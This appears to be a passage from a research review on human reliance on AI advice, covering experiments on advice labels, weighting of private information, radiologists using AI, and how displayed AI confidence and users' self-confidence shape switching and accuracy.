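*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of labelling advice as human or AI depends on the task. Participants answered 32 questions of one kind, each with two possible answers, on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw advice under an icon of a person or a computer. Both groups saw the same advice and read that it was 80% accurate. The researchers counted a response as changed if the participant then moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length.

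| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Changed after "human" advice | Changed after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising a city | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Predicting income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The share of changed responses was about six percentage points higher when the label named the source people thought was better at the task. Among changed responses, the weight people gave the advice did not differ significantly between the two sources. This agrees with the reanalysis of Logg and colleagues' data, where the label mainly affected whether people adopted the advice outright.

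On three of the tasks, advice also improved people's accuracy more when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. On paintings, for example, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label. On sarcasm, it rose by 3.3 points with either label.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 dermatologists, who decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion and received advice from a real image classifier. The dermatologists changed almost the same share of their responses whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI (29.7%) or a person (29.8%). The sample was small, and an anonymous person is a poor substitute for a trusted colleague. As with the national security professionals, those with more years of practice were less likely to change their responses.

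Labels can also have the opposite effect. Önkal and colleagues (2009) found that people forecasting stock prices relied less on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a human. A user's belief about who is good at the particular task is therefore a better guide to reliance than a general rule that people favour one source. These experiments also usually do not measure how much weight the advice deserved. More recent research has focused on that question, especially in cases where the person knows something that the AI does not.

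### Using the same weight for every case

A shop manager may know that a product will be on the front page of next week's catalogue, while the forecasting algorithm sees only past sales. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people handle such knowledge badly because they use "naïve advice weighting". In this model, a person averages their own prediction with the algorithm's and uses the same weight *w* every time:

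final prediction = (1 − w) × own prediction + w × algorithm's prediction

People give the algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they have useful private information. A better method would be to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only as much as the private information justifies.

Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products, which is the correct estimate from the past data. The manager estimates 80 from the same data. For the first product, the manager has no private information, and actual sales are 100. For the second, the manager correctly expects the catalogue to add 40, so the manager predicts 120 and actual sales are 140.

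| Weight on the algorithm | Error on the first product | Error on the second product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 36 |
| Algorithm plus private information | 0 | 0 |

Changing the weight on the algorithm's advice reduces the error on one product but increases it on the other. A larger weight removes more of the manager's mistakes in reading the data but also more of what only the manager knows. The manager follows the algorithm too little on the first product and too much on the second, yet the average weight could look reasonable.

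Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. They confirmed the bias towards a constant weight and found that it increased prediction error by 20–61%. The bias means that the weight varies too little with the value of what the person knows. The weight can still vary between people and occasions, which is consistent with the mixture of declining, adopting and compromising in other studies.

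They then tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they showed participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it combined that information. Participants got better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm, and their error fell by 25%. This makes sense, because a manager can't tell whether the catalogue is private information without knowing whether the algorithm already uses it. In a third experiment, an intervention steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction, which reduced error by 34%.

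The second remedy resembles an earlier proposal in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. A system would ask people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks, rather than ask for their own forecast. In the example, the manager would answer 0 for the first product and 40 for the second, and their poor reading of the sales data would not enter the forecast.

Displayed confidence alone isn't enough to determine how much weight AI advice deserves. Two recommendations may both show 85% confidence, but one deserves less weight if the person has important information that the AI lacks, because the displayed figure can't account for that information.

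### Radiologists and AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first issued in 2023) studied the same problem with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities for each condition, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had no access to. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

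The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's, and became more accurate when the AI was very confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they could contribute information that the AI lacked.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers needed to know what each radiologist would have thought without the AI. Some participants therefore assessed the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget earlier answers. Others assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers fitted a model based on log-odds:

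final log-odds = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own information

For a Bayesian, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. The model allows two departures from this. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own view, which the researchers call "automation neglect". The radiologist may also treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both have looked at the same X-ray. The version of the model that best fitted the data included both mistakes.

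Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 30% chance of having a condition. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by four, but it may be partly based on a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed. The last column below shows a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 1).

| How much of the AI's evidence is new | Correct probability | This radiologist's probability |
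|---|---|---|
| None of it | 30% | 46% |
| Enough to double the odds | 46% | 46% |
| All of it | 63% | 46% |

The radiologist adjusts their estimate by the same amount every time, and is right only when the two mistakes cancel. If automation neglect were the only mistake, the radiologist would adjust too little but always in the right direction, and the AI would always help. Agarwal and colleagues prove this in their model, and show that the second mistake, treating the evidence as independent, allows a correct AI prediction to make decisions worse. Simply persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more would help in the last row and do harm in the first two.

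Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases are best left to either a radiologist or the AI working alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

Automation neglect also does not show whether people trust the AI too little or themselves too much. In the earlier example, a person who was 80% sure of A gave half weight to an AI showing 85% confidence in B, and ended up 37% sure of B. They would also have ended up at 37% if they had given the AI full weight but exaggerated their own log-odds by 63%. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing many cases in which the strength of the evidence varies on each side.

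*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites the 2023 version of the radiology paper as attributing radiologists' under-response to the AI to too little confidence in it. The current version takes no position on whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand how the AI works. In their own fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people under-responded to the AI almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information.

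## How people respond to higher or lower displayed confidence

People tend to assume that an advisor who sounds sure knows more, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone taught, reported that most participants thought the overconfident advisor was more knowledgeable, even though both advisors had predicted the same number of stocks correctly.

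Relying on an advisor's confidence is sensible when the advisor is calibrated, but it is a mistake once people have seen that the confidence is unwarranted. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested whether people keep relying on it even then. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs and received advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs". Confident advisors expressed 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Some advisors were right about every photograph, and others were always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds.

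In the second study, 377 participants received free feedback on the advisor's accuracy, had the option to give up a prize lottery ticket to get it, or received no feedback.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight given to a confident advisor | Weight given to an unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

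The gap in the last row is not statistically significant. With free feedback, participants responded to accuracy instead, giving accurate advisors a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart, so they followed both about equally. All these weights are probably a little too high, because the formula counted a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

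People were also less likely to check a confident advisor. When feedback cost a ticket, 35% of participants with a confident advisor bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident advisor. An overconfident advisor can therefore go undetected partly because confidence makes checking seem unnecessary.

The feedback in this experiment was unusually clear, because a calibrated advisor who claims 95% confidence would be wrong five times in a row only about three times in ten million. Most overconfidence is harder to detect. Suppose an AI always displays 80% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. After ten questions, a user would typically have seen seven correct answers, but a calibrated AI displaying 80% would also get seven or fewer right about a third of the time.

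Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, cites experiments by Pulford and colleagues in which confident people had more influence whether they communicated face to face or by computer. This suggests that confidence can persuade without a firm voice or a steady gaze, so a confidence score on a screen could plausibly have the same effect.

### When the advisor is an AI

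Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, showed people an AI's prediction and how many times out of 10 such predictions were right. They compared how often people switched to the AI's prediction across five bands of displayed confidence. People switched at about the same rate when displayed confidence was 80% or lower, and more often when it was higher. They therefore used the displayed confidence, at least at the top of the range, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

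This can happen when people know nothing that the AI doesn't. If the AI is right on 60% of the cases where it displays 60% confidence, and people are also right on 60% of them, they do equally well choosing the AI's answer or their own.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence is systematically too high or too low. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups of 42 people, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

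In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same task. The researchers first told them whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then gave them ten practice questions with feedback.

| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
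| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

People alone are right about 65% of the time on these photographs, so the group with the calibrated AI reached roughly 77%, better than either the people or the AI alone. Displaying confidence ten points too high or too low removed around 40% or more of the gain. Without help, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

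With help, about three quarters recognised the problem, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People who learned that the AI was overconfident adopted its advice much less often. They adopted it even less often than people with the calibrated AI did, although both AIs were equally accurate. The explanation they read may have contributed, because its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

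That can't explain how people responded when they learned that the AI was underconfident. They had good reason to follow it more often than its displayed confidence alone would justify, but they hardly did, and their trust in its predictions fell. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI by social standards and see too little confidence as a lack of skill. Users who learn that an AI's percentages are wrong may conclude that the AI is bad, even when it is more accurate than those percentages indicate. Correcting the displayed figures is therefore better than warning users about calibration.

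### Confidence that matches the answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used confidence labels instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the advice of a supposed AI and could revise both. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on exactly half the puzzles. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% alone, so the advice was useful.

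Each recommendation came with a statement in Italian that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers called the confidence "calibrated" on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" on seven, where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice on the calibrated puzzles, but by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

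Fregosi and colleagues calculated two ratios to show where people went wrong. *Automation bias* compares how often people end up wrong with how often they stay right when they were right at first and the AI is wrong. *Conservatism bias* compares how often people stay wrong with how often they correct themselves when they were wrong at first and the AI is right. Lower is better for both. The percentages in the table are approximate conversions that treat each ratio as one count divided by the other.

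| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| People misled by wrong advice | 32% | 7% | 12% |
| Conservatism bias | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| People corrected by right advice | 65% | 41% | 14% |

About two thirds of the people who started with a wrong answer corrected it after seeing correct advice labeled high confidence, compared with about one in seven when the correct advice was labeled low confidence. The high-confidence label also made wrong advice much more harmful.

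Comparing calibrated with miscalibrated confidence adds little to this. When the AI is wrong, the "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" puzzles are the same, so the automation bias is 0.46 for both. The gains of 20 points with calibrated confidence and 2 points with miscalibrated confidence are what we would expect if people simply followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, because that strategy works only when confidence is calibrated.

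This use of "calibrated" also differs from the usual one, under which an AI that displays 70% confidence should be wrong three times in ten. Under the case-by-case definition, an AI can be calibrated throughout only if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of that separation than for the value of calibration in the usual sense. Li and colleagues came closer to testing calibration, but they too matched only the AI's average confidence to its average accuracy.

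Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle had the same confidence label for everyone. Some of the difference between 20 and 2 points could therefore come from the puzzles themselves, for example if the right answer was easier to recognise on some of them once people saw it. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend randomising the order and the confidence. Differences between the puzzles seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, but they make its exact size unreliable.

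They also suggest that participants partly sensed when the confidence was wrong, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful on calibrated puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4). A simpler possible explanation is that more of the calibrated puzzles had high-confidence advice, which people rated as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87). People relied heavily on the confidence label even though it was almost useless as a guide, matching the correctness of the answer on only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label.

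### Showing confidence or hiding it

These experiments compare different confidence levels, so they can't show whether people would do better with no confidence display. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested this with 135 people sorting noisy pictures into 16 categories. One group saw only the AI's top answer, while the other saw all its candidate answers, shaded darker where the AI was more confident. Each person worked with one of three classifiers and learned the correct answer after each picture.

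| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of changing an answer | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as good as people | +41% | No significant effect |
| Better than people | −30% | +14% |

These are changes in odds, and the changes in probability are smaller. For example, if people would otherwise be right 60% of the time, showing the weakest classifier's confidence would lower that to about 54%, and showing the strongest classifier's would raise it to about 63%.

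With the strongest classifier, people who saw its confidence relied on it less and did better than people who saw only its top answer. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the display let people keep their own answer when they were sure and the classifier's confidence was low. People who saw only the top answer had to judge the classifier by its general record, and they followed it too often.

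The display made people follow bad advice from the weakest classifier. This classifier's confidence was also the most poorly calibrated of the three, so it may have misled people by showing high confidence when it was wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy, because the same classifier was worst on both.

Besides confidence, the shading showed people the AI's alternative answers, which may have caused some of the extra switching. If the AI ranked "truck" second, for example, people who saw the shading could switch to "truck", or keep it if it was already their answer, but people who saw only the top answer didn't have that information. Displaying a confidence level for the top answer alone would better isolate the effect of confidence.

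### The shape of the response curve

A *response curve* shows how reliance changes as displayed confidence rises. Its shape seems to differ between experiments. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found a curve that was almost flat up to 80% and then rose. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, the curve was nearly straight, with adoption rising 17 points between average confidence of 60% and 70% and another 13 points between 70% and 80%. In the puzzles, the share of people corrected by right advice rose fairly evenly from low to medium to high confidence, but the share misled by wrong advice jumped only at high confidence.

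Such differences could arise even if everyone used the same rule. Under the Bayesian benchmark for a two-way question, people should switch to the AI's answer when its displayed confidence exceeds their own. Each person's curve of switching against the AI's confidence is then a step, and a group's curve depends on how sure its members are of their own answers.

Suppose the people who disagree with an AI have self-confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If they follow the benchmark, 20% of them switch when the AI displays 60%, 40% switch when it displays 70%, and the share keeps rising in a straight line. If their self-confidence all lies between 80% and 90% instead, nobody switches until the AI displays more than 80%, and everyone has switched at 90%. People in the second case still compare every displayed percentage with their own, but a researcher who saw their curve might conclude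 that they ignore low percentages.

A curve for changes in confidence should look different from a curve for switches. On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.81, so people should respond about twice as strongly to the second increase. A curve that steepens above 80% is evidence of bias only if it steepens more than this. People may also distort the probabilities (probability weighting), which could bend the curve further.

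A single curve is therefore unlikely to describe every task. A curve fitted to one group of people will probably not fit a group with different self-confidence unless the model includes self-confidence.

### Whether low confidence does more harm than high confidence does good

In the city experiment, underconfidence and overconfidence reduced the accuracy gain by similar amounts. Compared with the calibrated AI, the gain was 5.4 points lower with the underconfident AI and 4.7 points lower with the overconfident AI. With help, the reductions were 5.6 and 4.5 points. The underconfident AI did slightly worse both times, but these differences are small for groups of 42.

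On the puzzles where the AI was right, high confidence raised the share of people corrected by about 24 points compared with medium confidence, and low confidence lowered it by about 27. When the AI was wrong, high confidence raised the share misled by about 25 points, but low confidence also misled more people than medium confidence did. However, the labels appeared on different puzzles, and people who start with the right answer to a hard puzzle may be hard to mislead whatever the label.

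Whether more reliance on the AI improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. Switching to the AI's answer regardless of who is right may barely improve accuracy, as in the earlier example of 200 questions. Making every recommendation look more confident mostly leads to more of these indiscriminate switches. Displayed confidence is much more useful when it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

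Low confidence may also affect people in ways that switching doesn't measure. In experiments with human advisors, Woo found that people often became less confident when an advisor agreed with them but sounded unsure, even though the evidence was clear. This happened most consistently when they were much more confident than an advisor described as an expert. They may have taken the advisor's doubt as a sign that the question was harder than they had thought.

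### When the AI accuses someone of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied advice that accuses someone of lying, whereas the experiments above asked about cities, pictures and puzzles, where a confident answer hurts no one. The 373 participants read short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, and judged whether each was true. A supposed lie-detection AI gave its verdict on a slider from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants answered on the same kind of slider. Some learned that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate.

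The researchers measured how far each participant's answer was from the AI's. This gap grew as the AI displayed more confidence, especially when its judgment was "lie". They concluded that people reject confident AI judgments, particularly accusations of lying. This would be the reverse of the confidence heuristic.

But the gap can grow even when people respond to confidence in the normal direction. Suppose the slider runs from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), and someone who would answer 60 alone always moves halfway towards the AI. If the AI answers 45, the person answers 52.5 and the gap is 7.5. If the AI answers 5, the person answers 32.5 and the gap is 27.5. The person moves much further towards "lie" in the second case but gives the AI the same weight in both. With the 89% AI, the average gaps were almost the same as in this example, at 7.9 for the least confident accusations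 and 26.4 for the most confident.

Adding the published gaps to the AI's scores gives people's approximate average answers. The table uses the midpoint of each confidence band as the AI's score.

| AI's verdict | AI's score | People's answer, 89% AI | People's answer, 54% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 31 | 45 |
| Lie, moderately confident | 25.5 | 40 | 47 |
| Lie, indecisive | 45 | 53 | 51 |
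| Truth, indecisive | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Truth, moderately confident | 74.5 | 71 | 64 |
| Truth, very confident | 95 | 80 | 72 |

People leaned more towards "lie" when the AI made an accusation more confidently. With the 89% AI, their average answer fell from 53 to 31 as the AI's score fell from 45 to 5. Their answers moved less than the AI's score did, so people seem to have under-responded to its confidence rather than reversed direction.

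Whether the AI said "lie" or "truth" still mattered. People's answers to equally confident verdicts of "lie" and "truth" averaged between 55 and 59 at every confidence level and for both AIs, where 50 would mean no lean either way. People leaned towards believing the accounts by roughly the same amount however confident the AI was. Loconte and colleagues point to a general tendency to assume honesty and to the social consequences of a false accusation. Either could produce a constant lean without people distrusting confidence itself. The experiment didn't ask people for an answer before they saw the advice, so we can't tell how far any individual moved.

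People also responded to the AI's overall accuracy. As accusations went from indecisive to very confident, answers moved by about 22 points when the AI was 89% accurate and only 6 when it was 54% accurate. It makes sense to discount near-certainty from a system that is barely better than chance. Sah and colleagues similarly found that confidence matters less when people know how accurate the advisor is.

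People were too sceptical of the 89% AI. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so this AI was just as reliable when it sounded indecisive as when it sounded sure. About half the accounts were true, so the right answer after a verdict of "lie" was about 11 at every level of confidence. Even at 31, people's answers were far from this. Their judgments also separated lies from truths less well than the AI's did. Given a random true account and a random false one, people using this AI would rate the true one higher 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. With the 54% AI, the right answer after "lie" was about 46, so people's scepticism was roughly correct.

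### Percentages, labels and words

The experiments displayed confidence as a frequency out of 10, a percentage with a coloured bar, a verbal label, shading and a slider. No experiment gave different people the same advice in different formats, so we can't tell from the results which format works best. For example, the flat curve below 80% might come from the "times out of 10" wording, or from the task and the participants.

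Percentages show everyone the same quantity, which researchers can check against outcomes and convert to log-odds. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because labels are usually easier to understand and because people may interpret the same percentage differently. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

Confidence labels are ambiguous because people can attach different probabilities to the same label. Suppose a person is 80% sure of A, and an AI recommends B and is "highly confident". If the person takes this to mean 75%, adding the log-odds gives a probability of 43% for B, and they should keep A. If they take it to mean 90%, the probability of B is 69%, and they should switch. Two people could therefore both reason perfectly and still respond in opposite ways. A researcher using labels has to find out what probability people attach to each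 one before deciding whether they adjusted too little to the advice. Showing confidence through shading has the same problem, even with a colour key.

Verbal hedges such as "probably" are similarly vague, but people don't necessarily hold them against an advisor. Woo reviews experiments by Gaertig and Simmons on sports results and stock prices, in which people were not put off by advice that gave a range or used cautious wording. In another study, investors preferred financial forecasts given as ranges to single figures, and found the ranges more credible. An advisor who claims to be certain where nobody can be may seem less competent.

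The exact choice of words may matter less. In five experiments, Woo tested whether people prefer advisors whose wording suits the kind of uncertainty in the task, and found that they paid limited attention to this fit. The advisors were people, though, and someone who reads "probably" from an AI may wonder whether it reflects a calculated probability or is only a turn of phrase. Testing this would require showing people the same AI recommendations with a percentage, a label or a hedge, and asking what probability they took each one to mean.

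## The person's own confidence and agreement with the AI

Two people who see the same recommendation with the same displayed confidence can respond differently because one is surer of their own answer. This fits the Bayesian benchmark, in which a person should switch answers only if the AI's displayed confidence exceeds their own. In experiments, people rely on an AI less when they are surer of themselves, but this helps them only if their confidence reflects their accuracy.

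Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with eight possible answers in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time if it was 5.

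Each extra point of student confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). This estimate controls for whether the student and the AI were right, so the pattern is not just due to confident students being right more often. The analysis used only 206 disagreements, and the researchers chose it after the experiment. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but the percentages at each confidence level are rough.

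*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger experiment. In it, 121 people read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, using a slider from −100 to 100. The researchers measured self-confidence as the distance from zero. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, with a stated accuracy randomly set to 51% or 80%, and answered again. The table shows how often they accepted the AI's prediction when it differed from their own.

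| Self-confidence | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Below the median | 39.8% | 44.9% |

Unsure people accepted advice from an AI that was barely better than a coin toss more often than confident people accepted advice from one described as 80% accurate. This can be reasonable, because someone with the confidence slider near zero loses little by switching, and someone who is actually 90% likely to be right should reject the 80% AI. The unsure people's weak response to the AI's accuracy is harder to defend. Their acceptance rates for the two AIs, 39.8% and 44.9%, did not differ significantly, yet a person who is 55% sure should always accept an independent prediction that is 80% likely to be right.

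### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. On each trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. After every trial, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

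Each 10-point increase in a person's rating of their belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and each 10-point increase in their self-confidence rating lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI matters more. But the coefficients, 1.92 and −1.54, differ in size by only slightly more than the standard error of either one, so people may simply have compared the two ratings and chosen the higher.

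When the researchers left belief in the AI out of the model, a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered the odds by only about 10%. This would happen if people who rate themselves highly on a task also tend to rate the AI highly, perhaps because the task looks easy. A model that includes only self-confidence can therefore underestimate the effect of self-confidence.

People also revised their belief in the AI only about half as far after each result as a Bayesian would. They carried this belief from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief three points higher at the start of the next.

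Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied a task with no single right answer. In their first study, 200 people wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. Participants asked for one 81% of the time. The odds of asking were about five times as high with each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI, and about 80% lower with each standard deviation increase in self-confidence.

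Confidence mattered much less once people had the AI's plan. The researchers measured reliance by how similar a person's plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the similarity by 0.03, and the same increase in confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. Self-confidence therefore seems to have more effect on whether people consult the AI than on how much of its answer they use, at least when copying is easy. More than half of the plans from people who asked for advice were over 80% similar to the AI's.

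### Changing people's self-confidence

Most attempts to improve how people rely on AI change what the AI displays. Takayanagi and colleagues propose *self-confidence shaping*, which changes the person's self-confidence instead. They estimated the possible benefit by comparing how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice.

| | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 27.9% | 41.2% |
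| Accepted wrong advice | 20.9% | 43.2% |

If confident people became unsure whenever the AI was right, they might accept correct advice 41.2% of the time instead of 27.9%, a 47.6% relative increase. If unsure people became confident whenever the AI was wrong, they might accept wrong advice 20.9% of the time instead of 43.2%, a 51.6% relative reduction. Takayanagi and colleagues describe these as potential performance improvements of nearly 50%.

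The gain in accuracy would be much smaller than these changes in acceptance rates. Suppose the AI is right in half of the disagreements, and high and low self-confidence are equally common. People are now right in about 51% of disagreements, and with both changes they would be right in about 60%. Their accuracy would stay the same where they already agreed with the AI.

Even this gain assumes perfect control over people's confidence. The system would also have to detect whether the AI was right before choosing to raise or lower someone's confidence, and if it could do that, it could just give the correct answer. Otherwise, it could only shift everyone's confidence in the same direction. In the example, making everyone confident would raise accuracy on disagreements to 53.5%, and making everyone unsure would lower it to 49%, because unsure people accepted wrong advice about as often as correct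 advice.

The estimate also assumes that people whom the system makes unsure would act like people who were already unsure. Those who were already unsure may have faced harder questions or known less about finance, so their behaviour may not predict how the others would act.

Takayanagi and colleagues showed that self-confidence is partly predictable. Their best model used people's traits and the text of each summary to predict whether someone's confidence would be high or low, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that people were more confident after reading summaries with positive or negative wording than after neutral ones. However, the correlation between the strength of the wording and self-confidence was only 0.22, so wording strength accounted for about 5% of the variation in confidence. Rewording a summary could also change which way people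 expect the share price to move.

### When self-confidence is worth following

Suppose two people are each right 65% of the time, and each reports 90% confidence in half of their answers and 70% in the other half. An AI is right 70% of the time on both halves. Each person keeps the answers they are surer of and uses the AI's answer for the rest.

| | Accuracy of "90%" answers | Accuracy of "70%" answers | Accuracy after using the AI for the "70%" answers |
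|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Second person | 65% | 65% | 67.5% |

The first person does better than the AI alone and the second does worse, even though both are overconfident by 15 points on average. Which of them should follow their self-confidence depends on whether they are right more often when they are surer, and average overconfidence doesn't measure this.

There is some evidence that more confident people perform better, but the link can be weak. In a second study by Colombatto and colleagues, with 300 people, participants who were one standard deviation more confident before writing a plan included only about three percentage points more of the steps in a model answer. The students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment solved just 37% of the puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, but their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. That rating isn't a probability,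 so it doesn't prove they were overconfident, but they had a lot to gain from advice and were often sure enough to reject it.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how well a careful comparison of a person's confidence with an AI's could guide the choice between their answers. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions, including some about facts, long texts and possible deception. The researchers used part of the data to convert both sides' confidence into calibrated probabilities and to find good rules for choosing between the two answers, then tested the rules on the rest.

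The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the majority of people chose the right answer on 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between their answers would have reached about 78%. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The rules failed largely because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Experts might have been right more often where the AI was wrong, but a rule would still have needed to identify those questions.

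### What happens when the AI agrees

These acceptance rates cover only cases where the person and the AI disagree. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) also covers cases where they agree. Its 81 participants each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A supposed AI then gave a spoken recommendation with a short explanation. The researchers had scripted it to agree with the participant half the time, whatever the participant had chosen.

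| | Average change in confidence | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed | +0.96 | 324 |
| AI disagreed | −0.09 | 324 |
| AI disagreed and the person kept their diagnosis | −0.36 | 176 |
| AI disagreed and the person switched | +0.24 | 148 |

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. It made no detectable difference whether the AI's voice sounded human or mechanical.

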